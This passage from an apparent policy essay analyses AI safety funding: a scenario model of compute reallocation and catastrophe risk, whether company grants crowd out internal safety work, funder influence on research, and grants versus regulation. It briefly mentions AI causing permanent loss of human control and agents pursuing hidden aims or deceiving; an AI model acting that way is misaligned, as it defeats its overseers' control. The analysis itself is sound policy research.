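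Catastrophe in the model means that people permanently lose control of AI. The danger grows as models become more capable, and it has two sources. Some of it builds up with every month that a risky model is in use, and the rest comes from each step up in capability, however slowly the company takes it. Gan adds the two over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, and converts it into a probability:

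probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−cumulative hazard)

At full speed the cumulative hazard is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%.

Safety research reduces all the hazard that is still to come. Gan assumes that half of what researchers learn needs no dedicated compute, because they can learn it by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

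speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The model also limits what customers can lose. In the main case, a regulator allows them to give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period, equal to about two months' worth. Gan assumes that this value also follows a square root, so the loss is:

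1 − √(customer share ÷ 45%)

Customers reach the 11.5% limit when their share falls from 45% to 35.2%. If capability research stays at 50%, safety gets the remaining 14.8%, almost three times its original 5%. Learning speeds up by 36%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%.

Using the safety compute early works even better. In the best plan of this kind that Gan found, safety research gets more than a third of all compute at the start and drops back to 5% by the halfway point in capability, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to 51%. Early research helps more because it protects people from then on. Customers also lose less, because the company has fewer chips at the start and its models aren't yet as useful.

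Gan also ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which the same approach reduced to 14%. The cumulative hazard falls by nearly half in both cases.

### Customers or capability research?

The extra compute can come from capability research instead of from customers, but this delays every later model. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days. Safety researchers get more time before each new level of danger, but people are also exposed for longer to the risky models that already exist.

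On balance, the delay helps. In the main case, a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces the hazard 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But taking compute from capability research may also hurt customers more, because they have to wait for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when the period ends.

The better choice depends on whether customers could use that freed compute. If they could use all of it immediately, they lose a lot by waiting, and Gan finds that the compute for safety should come from customers. If they couldn't use any of it, they lose much less by waiting, and some of the compute should come from capability research too.

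The choice also depends on capability research's initial share of compute. Taking one percentage point from that share slows research less when the share is 65% than when it is 50%. Gan puts the turning point at 64%. Above that, taking the safety compute from capability research costs less than taking it from customers, even when customers could immediately use everything that becomes available at the end of the period.

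To see which side of that line a real company is on, Gan turns to Anthropic's registration statement. Compute for paying customers was at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest follows by subtraction:

100% − 27% = 73%

Gan writes that "at least 73 percent" of the spending went elsewhere because the 27% is a maximum. Of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in those six months, that is at most $2.4 billion for paying customers and at least $6.5 billion for everything else.

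Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research, because "everything else" accounts for 73%, above the 64% threshold. But that category also includes safety research, free use of Claude and Anthropic's own use of its models. If those three account for more than nine percentage points, capability research would fall below 64% and the conclusion could change. Gan accepts that this is possible.

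The figures also change quickly. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of compute spending in 2025, leaving at least 62% for other uses. That minimum is just below the threshold. Anthropic could partly settle the question by publishing separate figures for free users and internal use.

### Results of a scenario

The 75% and the 51% are results of a scenario, not measurements. The 75% comes from an example that the AI Futures Project offered only as an illustration, saying it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would develop and how hard it would be to control. The same example supposes that strict safety rules could reduce the risk to 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well, so its results can't be evidence that it does.

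Other assumptions matter just as much. In the main case, the danger ends after the 18 months. If it continues at full strength, the probability of catastrophe is 99.98% at full speed and 99.25% when safety gets a constant share of about 14.5%. Gan also assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its compute and enforce the split, which would require much better records than Anthropic's best-effort labels.

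The model is more useful for comparing choices than for predicting risk. Replacing the 75% figure with 25% changes the estimated risk but not which group should give up compute. In the main case, also allowing cuts to capability research improves on the best early-spending plan by less than one percentage point. At that level of sacrifice, the timing of safety research matters more than which group gives up the compute.

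## Whether outside grants replace safety work inside the company

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on its own safety work and then starts giving $10 million a year in outside grants. The grants have replaced some internal work if the company's total safety spending rises by less than $10 million.

| Total with grants | Internal spending | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Falls to $90 million | The grants are a substitute and have crowded out an equal amount of internal work |
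| $110 million | Stays at $100 million | The grants come on top of internal work and leave it unchanged |
| $120 million | Rises to $110 million | The grants are a complement, and each dollar brings another dollar of internal work |

A total of $104 million would mean that the grants had crowded out 60% of their own value.

A company's internal safety spending should be compared with what it would have spent without the grants, which may be very different from what it spent last year. If a fast-growing company was going to raise its internal budget from about $100 million to $200 million but raised it to $190 million instead, the grants may have replaced $10 million of internal work even though the budget grew.

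Additionality, the amount of research that happens only because of a grant, also depends on the recipient's other funding options. If Coefficient Giving would have paid for the same project, the company's grant may have added little, even if internal spending stayed at $100 million.

### The argument for replacement

The argument that grants replace internal work has three premises and a conclusion:

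1. A company has a limited budget for safety.
2. Grants earn as much public credit as internal safety work and cost less.
3. Managers respond to public credit.
4. So when a company starts making grants, its internal safety work shrinks.

Competition for a limited budget can't by itself reduce internal safety work much. Cash grants use little of what internal safety teams are short of, such as chips and experienced staff, and the money might come from a communications or policy budget rather than the safety budget. Even if a $10 million grant programme displaced its full value in safety compute at Anthropic, which is worth $1.4 billion a year at a rough estimate, the cut would be only 0.7%. Grants would cause a serious loss only if their publicity let managers cut internal safety spending by far more than the grants cost.

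The Future of Life Institute's index gives companies credit for both outside grants and internal safety work, which is roughly what the premise requires. Studies of other industries disagree about how much donations help a company. *Winning us with trifles* (Luo, Kaul and Seo, 2018) found that donations by American oil companies worked like insurance for their reputations. *The Value of Corporate Citizenship* (Minor, 2015) separated contributions, which build up goodwill, from investments in social responsibility, which improve what investors believe about the firm. After a damaging event, firms with more of these investments saved an average of $1 billion in value, while firms that had made contributions lost value, possibly because the gifts looked insincere. If grants resemble contributions and internal safety work resembles investments, grants are cheaper but earn less credit.

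OpenAI's experience in April 2026 also suggests that companies don't automatically get credit for funding outside safety research. OpenAI announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers a few hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) covered both events together and asked whether such a programme could be a meaningful substitute for in-house research.

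The best evidence that managers respond to credit for giving comes from the same oil companies, where those that gave more later spilled more. Each $100,000 donated was followed the next year by additional spills that caused $160,000 to $1.9 million in damage, according to Carlson School of Management's *Carlson Faculty Show The Dark Side of Corporate Philanthropy Reputation Insurance*. The link held only for spills within the company's control, and only in states where companies faced weak scrutiny.

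Luo and colleagues offer two explanations, and the data fit either. Companies that know their reputation protects them may become less careful, which would support the replacement argument. Or companies that already expect to cause harm may donate more in advance, in which case the donations don't make anyone less careful.

Companies can also do good in response to harm they have already done. *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility* followed nearly 3,000 listed companies over 15 years and found that those that did more harm later did more good, especially in industries under heavy public scrutiny. An AI company might likewise start a grant programme because its safety record has been criticised. Its internal safety work would then look weak next to its grants even though the grants hadn't weakened it.

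Scrutiny of whether outside grants replace internal safety work is weak, because nobody outside an AI company can see its safety budget the way reporters can see an oil spill. On this question, frontier AI companies are therefore less like the oil companies in states with strong scrutiny than their press attention would suggest.

### Moral licensing

Managers might also cut internal safety work without any deliberate calculation because of moral licensing, the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad afterwards. In the original 2001 experiment, participants who had chosen a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another.

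*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) found a small effect of 0.31 standard deviations, but published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones, a common sign that researchers leave null results unpublished. An earlier paper, *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, tried to repeat a well-known finding that people give less to charity after writing about their own good traits. All three attempts failed, including one with 940 participants.

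A much larger test found less support for moral licensing. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, picked studies at random from the literature and repeated them online with samples two and a half times as large. Of the 25 findings they tested, 73% had originally shown licensing. In the replications, 8% showed licensing, 72% showed no effect, and 20% showed the opposite effect, where people who had done good went on to do more good.

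*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, which pools 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, may explain the failed replications. After correcting for publication bias, it found a licensing effect of about half a standard deviation when other people could observe the participants, and no effect when they couldn't. Participants in online replications usually sit alone at a screen.

A company that announces a grant has an audience, so the version of the effect that has held up, in which other people are watching, would apply to it. But these experiments mostly measure what one person does shortly after a small good deed, whereas many people argue over a safety budget for months.

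In a field experiment closer to corporate life, the economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired workers online to transcribe images and paid part of the wage upfront, which made it easy to cheat. They told some workers that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education work. The published version, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, covers more than 1,500 workers and reports that 24% more workers shirked when the employer introduced the donation. But these workers cheated their employer, and List and Momeni didn't test whether managers who donate then neglect the public.

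Supporting good causes can also strengthen a company's internal work by attracting staff. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes another experiment, in which 26% more people were interested in a data-entry job when the recruiting email said the work would help underprivileged children. That was nearly as effective as raising pay from $11 to $15 an hour. If grants make an AI company more attractive to safety researchers, managers who want credit may end up with a larger internal team.

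Moral licensing therefore adds little to the replacement argument. The oil study is better evidence because it concerns real companies and real harm, but it covers only one industry and can't distinguish careless donors from donors who expected trouble.

### What outsiders add

Outside grants are more likely to add to a company's own safety work, rather than replace it, if they fund work that its staff don't do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 383 safety and reliability papers from five large AI companies with 795 from six American universities. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and that only the universities still published research on ethics and bias.

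This looks like a division of labour, but it could also be replacement. If a company stops studying bias because academics already do, total bias research falls, even if the company spends the savings on alignment. Neither group paid much attention to high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses, which only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with.

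A better test is to see what companies do when outside research grows for reasons unrelated to them. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to American listed companies between 1980 and 2015. University research depends heavily on federal agencies, whose budgets shift with the political make-up of congressional subcommittees. The economists used those shifts to separate the effect of university science from the effect of a technology boom, which would raise university and company research together.

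PhD graduates and university patents had opposite effects on corporate research. When the number of relevant PhD graduates rose by one standard deviation, a company's patents rose by about 53% and its scientific papers by about 22%. When relevant university patents rose by one standard deviation, the company's patents fell by about 51% and its papers by about 33%. University papers alone made little difference. The later version of the study, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, reports the same general pattern, but university papers helped more in the life sciences and at companies near the technological frontier.

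By analogy, a grant that trains a doctoral student should lead to more internal safety work, because the company can later hire that person. A grant for a finished tool may lead to less, because once SecureBio has written a good virology test, OpenAI has less reason to write its own. This replacement is harmless if OpenAI's biologists move on to something else. Arora and colleagues also found that companies at the technological frontier cut back less in response to outside inventions and gained more from trained people, which is encouraging for grants from frontier AI companies. But they measured patents and papers, and companies have a commercial motive to patent that they often lack for safety work.

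Government subsidies for companies' own research are a less direct comparison, because the company receives the money, whereas an AI company that makes grants gives it away. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (Dimos and Pugh, 2016) combined 52 studies and found that public money didn't replace companies' own research spending, but didn't add much to it either.

Outside grants can also create safety work inside the company. If a university group with a $300,000 grant finds a way round a model's safeguards, the company may need several engineers to spend weeks fixing the problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside test results help companies improve their safeguards. Grants complement internal work in this way only if the company acts on the results, which it is most likely to do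 when they are public and embarrassing.

### Models that outsiders can't reach

Much safety work needs access to a model before its release, or to its internal workings, and grants seldom come with either. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester can send questions to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to retrain the model.

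Outsiders usually get black-box access and little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access is at the developer's discretion and rarely comes more than a few weeks before launch. OpenAI (2026) gives the outside researchers in its Safety Fellowship a stipend, computing support and a mentor, but no access to its internal systems.

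An outside group therefore can't check a half-trained model for deception or watch the AI agents that a company uses in its own research. This limited access makes it less likely, on technical grounds, that grants will replace such work, but a company can still cut the work and point to its grants. That would be more harmful than if outsiders had access, because nobody would then be doing the work.

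Companies have reason to be careful, because a tester who can retrain a model could learn how to defeat its safeguards, and a leak could help thieves or competitors. Staff also have to set up and supervise the access, which takes time from other safety work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly solve these problems with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. A grant with a month of supervised white-box access could be far more useful to a safety researcher than a larger grant without it.

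### A market with too little safety

A company may also spend too little on safety for reasons unrelated to grants. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells model access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency, not the provider, pays for the resulting harm.

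The provider first decides how much to invest in safety training. It then bargains with each client over a fee. Each client decides how much safety training to add, and finally they compete for customers. A client's cost for each unit it produces, before the fee, is:

cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *k* is the client's own safety investment and *n* is the provider's. The exponent *ρ* lies between 0 and 1, because general training helps a travel agency less than training on the agency's own data. *a* covers the costs that more safety training can't remove, *b* sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and *β* sets how quickly training reduces them.

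Each client wants a certain level of protection and adds only what the provider hasn't supplied. If a client wants 100 units and the provider's training is worth 30, the client adds 70. If the provider doubles its contribution to 60, the client cuts its own to 40, and the total is still 100. This is complete crowding out, though between a provider and its client rather than between grants and internal work. The total rises only once the provider supplies more than 100 units and the client adds nothing.

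The provider gains from safety only through higher fees, and bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the clients. For a provider that charges subscriptions, and whose clients still do some safety training of their own, Tsoy's results give:

provider's investment ÷ best investment for the whole industry = φ^(1 ÷ (1 − ρ))

The provider's bargaining power, *φ*, also lies between 0 and 1. If *φ* and *ρ* are both one half, the provider invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The clients would gain as a group by paying it to invest more, but each bargains alone.

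Competition between clients works against under-investment. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so clients invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. If the provider does all the safety training, competition makes clients willing to pay more for it, so under-investment is no longer certain.

The effect of regulation depends on whether it applies to the clients' products or the provider's model. A minimum standard for the products raises safety if it is higher than what the clients would have chosen, but a very strict one may make them stop using AI. A minimum for the model may only shift work from the clients to the provider. In the example above, requiring the provider to go from 30 units to 60 leaves the total at 100, although it saves money because the provider does the training once for all clients. A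 high enough minimum raises the total, but it could drive the provider out of the market.

Fines for accidents make safety training more valuable and reduce profits. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, at the taxpayer's expense, as long as they go to whoever does the extra training. Moving existing liability from clients to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes on the cost.

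Tsoy doesn't include grants, but the same logic should apply to them. If a provider pays a university for a safety method that anyone can use, competitors benefit too, and the provider recovers even less of the value. A company could therefore spend too little on both internal safety and grants, without either replacing the other.

The model assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday errors such as toxic answers and bad advice. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk, the main concern of much grant-funded research.

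### Harm larger than the company

For catastrophes, the incentive to invest is probably weaker still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that those that invest heavily may fall behind faster rivals. The incentive is also limited because a company can't pay for damage greater than its own worth, which lawyers call being judgment-proof.

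Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the owners can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is $15 billion. They have no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk, although removing it would be worth up to $100 billion to society.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers an accident that causes about $20 billion in damages, which insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part. Anthropic could probably pay that amount from its cash and credit, but a small developer couldn't. No AI company could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe.

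*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making AI developers liable for catastrophic accidents up to a limit, whether or not they were careless, and requiring them to insure against that liability, as nuclear power companies must. Insurers would then have a reason to check how carefully a developer works. Grants don't increase what a company's owners would lose in an accident. Those that add to the company's own safety spending can pay for some of the work that owners have no financial reason to fund, but if the company is under-investing by billions, $10 million in grants won't make up the difference.

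### What OpenAI's record can show

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team five months after the team launched the Fast Grants. Managers may have wanted outside researchers to replace the team, but the departure of its two leaders explains the closure at least as well. If managers had wanted that replacement, they would probably have kept the grants going, but OpenAI's next large safety grant came almost two years later.

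The events of 2026 look more like replacement. The Next Web reports that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February, the same month as its $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project. The fellowship followed in April. But later that year the company also added costly internal monitoring of its AI agents, so outside funding and internal work grew together for a while. A single cause, such as public alarm about its agents, could have led to both. A few events at one company can't settle whether outside grants replace internal safety work.

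To tell whether grants replace internal safety work, researchers would need better data on several companies' yearly internal safety spending, from a few years before their grants began to a few years after. The figures should be split into staff, compute and cash, and defined the same way each year. Researchers would also need to know which budget the grants came from and what managers cut in the same planning round. Ideally, some grants would rise or fall for reasons unrelated to safety, as university funding did when the membership of congressional subcommittees changed.

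Funders can more easily find out whether recipients would have done the research without the grants, and they could start now with the 41 shortlisted applicants that the Alignment Project turned down. If most of those who narrowly missed out dropped their research, the grants probably paid for work that would not otherwise exist, but if most did it anyway with other money, the grants added less than they seem to have.

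## Whether company money shapes the research it pays for

Company-funded research can do part of a regulator's job only if the researchers are free to publish unfavorable results. If a legislature drops a plan for compulsory outside testing because university groups already test AI models with company money, the public depends on those groups to report a failed test. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities already find it hard to question or reproduce private AI systems, because companies hold most of the data, computing power and engineering talent. Doing so would be harder still if the companies could also influence the researchers they fund.

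### Influence before and after the results

The simplest way for a funder to shape research without altering the results is to choose the subject. In August 2026, OpenAI offered policy grants to people who would test, challenge and build on ideas the company had published in April. Recipients are free to conclude that one of those ideas is bad, but they are unlikely to spend the grant on an idea OpenAI left out.

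*The case for independent AI safety funding*, an appeal by a philanthropic grant-maker, argues that companies favour safety research that suits their strengths, such as testing large models for dangerous abilities, and neglect alignment theory and experiments on small models. The grant-maker had an interest in making this case. The appeal is partly out of date, since OpenAI has now paid for theory through the Alignment Project, but it still describes the AI Safety Fund fairly well.

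Strauss, Moure and colleagues found that companies' own safety papers also lean towards work done before a model's release and rarely cover harm once people are using it. The AI Safety Fund pays only for research on models already in use, but most of its projects study how such a model could be misused, which researchers can test without knowing anything about its actual users. To find out how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, they would need the company's records, and the findings could be used in a lawsuit. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid the subject. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because university researchers neglected medical uses almost as much.

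A funder can also influence results by choosing who gets the money. Suppose 20 equally good groups apply for ten grants, and half of them use methods that tend to find larger harms. If the company funds two groups from that half and eight from the other, it has tilted the results before anyone has collected data, even if every researcher is honest. Several companies choose the recipients themselves. Thinking Machines reviews proposals within a week of the deadline, according to its *Safety Research Grants*. For its grants on teenagers, OpenAI uses a panel of internal experts and advisers, who consider how well a project complements the company's own research and may prefer projects that involve ChatGPT. But they also give credit for the ability to produce trustworthy findings, whether or not these favour AI companies.

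After the research is done, a funder may be able to delay publication or ask for changes. Some secrecy in AI safety is legitimate, because a detailed account of how a model helps someone grow a virus could help an attacker. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a preliminary three-level scheme for results on AI and biology, in which some are public, some go only to trusted experts, and some stay private. The scheme reflects the thinking of the Forum's member companies, so developers are helping to decide which results about their own models are too dangerous to publish. Outsiders can't see the withheld results, so they would have trouble telling whether a result was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

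Self-censorship is the hardest kind of influence to detect. A researcher who hopes to renew a grant may drop an awkward question before writing the proposal, without anyone at the company asking. Short grants make this worse, because a researcher with one year of funding has to start looking for more almost immediately. Researchers may also hope for a job at the company. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites a study that found a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry.

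### What 50,000 papers can show

Gnewuch and Ruas measured how much AI research lists company funding and how often that research is cited. They collected 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences held between 1998 and 2022, concentrating on the last five years. They identified funders with Scopus, a publication database that takes funders' names mainly from papers' acknowledgements. One person checked the most common funders by hand, and software matched the rest against the resulting list of companies. Gnewuch and Ruas counted every funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, so the category is wider than the "Big Tech" in their title.

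The industry-funded share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022 it averaged 10%, while public bodies and non-profits funded 51%. The 10% is a minimum, because researchers sometimes forget to name a funder and the count excludes help such as free computing power or access to models.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Share with high citation impact |
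|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 12% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 4% |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 2% |

The last column exaggerates industry's lead. Its percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The industry group's h-index of 570 means that 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each. Dividing the h-index by the number of papers favours small groups. A group with ten papers, each cited ten times, has an h-index of 10 and a share of 100%. With a hundred such papers, its h-index would still be 10, but its share would be only 10%.

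Medians give a fairer comparison, and the median industry-funded paper received about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or non-profit money. But funding explains little of the difference in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and treat it as 13.3% of the variation, but the share is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

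They also describe industry-funded research as increasingly insular, meaning it tends to cite other industry-funded research. The share of its citations going to such papers was 2 percentage points above the average for the three funding groups. That average includes the industry group, so the gap with the other two was about 3 points. The other groups cited papers with their own type of funding even more disproportionately, so insularity is not unique to industry-funded research. Industry-funded papers also cited slightly newer research than papers with public or non-profit funding, but the average difference was only about seven weeks.

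None of these numbers measures bias in findings. Gnewuch and Ruas counted citations and didn't compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded papers. A paper can attract many citations because it introduces a useful tool, as Meta's paper on PyTorch, software for building AI models, did. Gnewuch and Ruas's data also cover all kinds of AI research, not just safety research, and stop in 2022, a year before the AI Safety Fund began.

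### The tobacco comparison

Research on passive smoking offers a more direct test. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, 1998) compared 106 reviews. Among reviewers with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. A similar test for AI could compare company-funded and independent studies of whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier.

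By then the tobacco industry had been funding research for more than 40 years. In January 1954, soon after an experiment in which cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, American tobacco companies announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in hundreds of newspapers. The public-relations firm Hill & Knowlton had advised the companies. A board of outside scientists reviewed the committee's grants. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

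Much of the research that the tobacco industry's council funded was sound biology, but little of it dealt directly with whether cigarettes made smokers ill. The companies' lawyers picked some of the projects. Freddy Homburger, who exposed hamsters to smoke under a contract with the council, later said that its representatives had pressed him not to use the word "cancer" and had threatened to end his funding. The industry cited its research programme as a sign that the question of whether smoking caused disease was still open. In 2006, a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had defrauded the public for decades and that the council had been part of the scheme.

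Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argued in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) that technology companies, like the tobacco industry, funded academics to appear responsible, influence universities and research plans, and find sympathetic experts. According to Gnewuch and Ruas, the Abdallas found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Those ties are a good reason to ask about conflicts of interest, but they don't show that anyone changed a finding. The figure would also be high if companies simply funded the best-known researchers.

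The comparison is strongest in how the funding is organised. Like the tobacco council, the AI Safety Fund is a joint project of competing companies, which announced it when governments were considering new rules and gave outside experts a role in it. Companies in either industry could also support excellent research on subjects that are safe for them while avoiding the question that matters most to their customers.

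The comparison with tobacco works much less well for the research itself. The tobacco council mostly avoided asking whether cigarettes were dangerous, while AI companies created their fund to pay for tests of whether their own products are dangerous. AI companies also say openly that their products could cause catastrophes, whereas cigarette makers spent decades denying the harm.

In one respect, AI companies have more power over researchers than the tobacco industry did. Epidemiologists could show that smoking caused lung cancer by following smokers for years, without any cigarette company's permission. A researcher who wants to study a closed model's inner workings, or what its users ask it, usually needs the developer's consent.

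### The AI Safety Fund changes hands

A separate non-profit consultancy, the Meridian Institute, originally administered the AI Safety Fund. In its November 2024 cybersecurity call, the fund told applicants that it was "independent of its funders" and that criticising those funders would not disqualify anyone. It also had a conflict-of-interest policy and wanted recipients to make their results freely available unless that would be dangerous.

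The AI Safety Fund was never completely separate from the companies. Meridian planned to draw on their technical and operational expertise, according to Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). At the launch, the Frontier Model Forum said the advisory committee would include experts from AI companies, independent scientists and people with grant-making experience.

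On 12 May 2025, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would close. It had run out of money, partly because changes in American policy had reduced funding for non-profits. The Forum, which dates the announcement to June, then took over the fund. Meridian's financial crisis is enough to explain the change without supposing that the companies wanted more control over the research.

The developers may have gained more control anyway, because their own industry body now manages the money for research on their models. In its notice of the transfer, the AI Safety Fund presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. This connection can help because the Forum can find out which tests developers lack and may be able to arrange better access to models. But a separate administrator is useful because it keeps some distance from the donors.

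The grants announced since the transfer are a poor test of the new arrangement because researchers applied for them while Meridian still ran the fund. At least some of the projects could embarrass the donors. For example, Apollo Research's monitors may detect a donor's AI agent pursuing hidden aims. The grants made with the remaining money will be a better test, because the Forum will be in charge from the start. The Forum could restore much of the fund's lost independence from its donors by letting an independent committee choose the projects.

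### The right to publish

OpenAI's two programmes on young people protect researchers in quite different ways. In November 2026, OpenAI signed a charter on AI and children at the Paris Peace Forum and promised $2 million to the research network connected with it. Under the charter, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and their findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*.

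If the network enforces these terms, OpenAI can't rewrite a conclusion or suppress a study. It can still influence what gets studied, since its money is for tools to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children. Legislators may also use the results while OpenAI is making its own case to them. In the same announcement, the company said it looked forward to engaging with European policymakers on the planned EU Kids Act.

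The $5 million for research on teenagers, which OpenAI had announced two months earlier, comes with weaker terms. Recipients must send the company an update in early 2027, which may include early findings, and a final report. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but doesn't require it. The call for proposals gives the company no right to block a paper, although recipients may have to sign a separate grant agreement. Even without pressure from OpenAI, a researcher with an awkward result could leave it in a report that only the company reads. Requiring publication would remove that option.

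Pooling money from several donors protects researchers only if the company doesn't control the choice of projects or the contract. In the Alignment Project, a government institute chooses the projects, which is a strong safeguard. But the *Grant Funding Agreement*, the standard contract of DSIT, the British department behind the programme, covers only the projects that DSIT funds. Other donors may use different terms, so two projects could pass the same review and still have different publication rights. OpenAI and the other donors should therefore publish their contracts too.

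Disclosure lets readers allow for a funder's possible influence on research, though it doesn't prevent that influence. A political campaign shows how much disclosure can matter. OpenAI reportedly pledged $10 million to support a child-safety bill in California, and many of the advocacy groups involved didn't know, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. Josh Golin, head of the non-profit FairPlay for Kids, declined to join the coalition behind the bill after discovering OpenAI's role (Futurism's *Open Secrets*). Applicants for the teen grants have to tell OpenAI about their industry funding, but readers need the same information in the published paper.

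### A good result for the model, a bad one for the company

The best defence of company funding is that few others can pay for this research on the same scale, and that the money sometimes produces results the funders won't like. The point about scale is weaker than it sounds, because public bodies and non-profits funded about five times as many papers as companies did in the sample that Gnewuch and Ruas studied. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was larger than all the company grant programmes put together. Access to unreleased models is much harder to get elsewhere than money is, but company grants seldom include it.

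SecureBio's virology test, which the AI Safety Fund supported, produced a result unwelcome to OpenAI, one of the fund's donors. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Jasper Götting and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the participating expert virologists on practical problems in virus research, even on questions chosen to match their specialties. The researchers named the model in the paper, which came out later in the month that OpenAI released o3.

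This shows that a pooled fund can support research that reflects badly on a donor. But the result was less damaging than it might have been, because OpenAI was already warning about biological risks, and a model that beats experts at their own work also impresses customers. Evidence that ChatGPT makes lonely teenagers lonelier would have no such benefit for OpenAI. Its teen grants could produce such evidence, and the company may see the first findings in early 2027, before the public does.

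## How voluntary spending can head off regulation

A company grant can influence legislation even when the researchers are completely free and publish everything they find. It only has to give legislators or voters the impression that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

### What a law does that a grant can't

A law binds even companies that would rather not comply. By contrast, OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project placed no duty on xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. A law also sets a minimum standard for every developer. If it requires them to test their models before release, a careful company no longer loses weeks to rivals that would otherwise skip the tests.

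Laws can compel disclosure too. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's spending comes from accounts it had to publish to sell shares on the stock market. The donors to the AI Safety Fund had no such duty and never published how much each gave.

Regulators can also punish a company for breaking a law. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the compute it was promised, and no regulator could fine the company or order it to provide the compute. If the law had set a minimum, an inspector could have demanded the company's records. This requires a government that employs inspectors, and many governments enforce their laws badly.

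Grants can produce the tests and knowledge that rules rely on, which laws seldom do. A rule requiring developers to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons is of little use until someone has worked out how to check. Legislators couldn't have written SecureBio's virology questions, and few regulators employ people who could. A funder can also replace a test quickly once every model passes it, whereas amending a law may take years.

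Evidence from factories suggests that voluntary and legal measures work best together. Toffel, Short and Ouellet used 31,915 audits of 14,922 establishments in 43 countries to study whether suppliers to multinational companies follow those companies' voluntary codes on working conditions. The codes were most effective in countries that had made binding legal commitments to protect workers and had a free press and active non-governmental organisations. If AI is similar, voluntary safety work will achieve the most where the law already requires some of it.

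Grants and laws serve different purposes, and a country could sensibly want both. They compete only if people treat a grant as a reason not to pass a law.

### Paying for a small change in the odds

Suppose a law would cost a company *C* and a voluntary programme costs it *F*. If the programme lowers the chance of the law by *Δp*, the company saves *Δp* × *C* on average. The programme therefore pays for itself when:

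*Δp* > *F* ÷ *C*

With *F* at $10 million and *C* at $2 billion, the threshold is:

$10 million ÷ $2 billion = 0.5%

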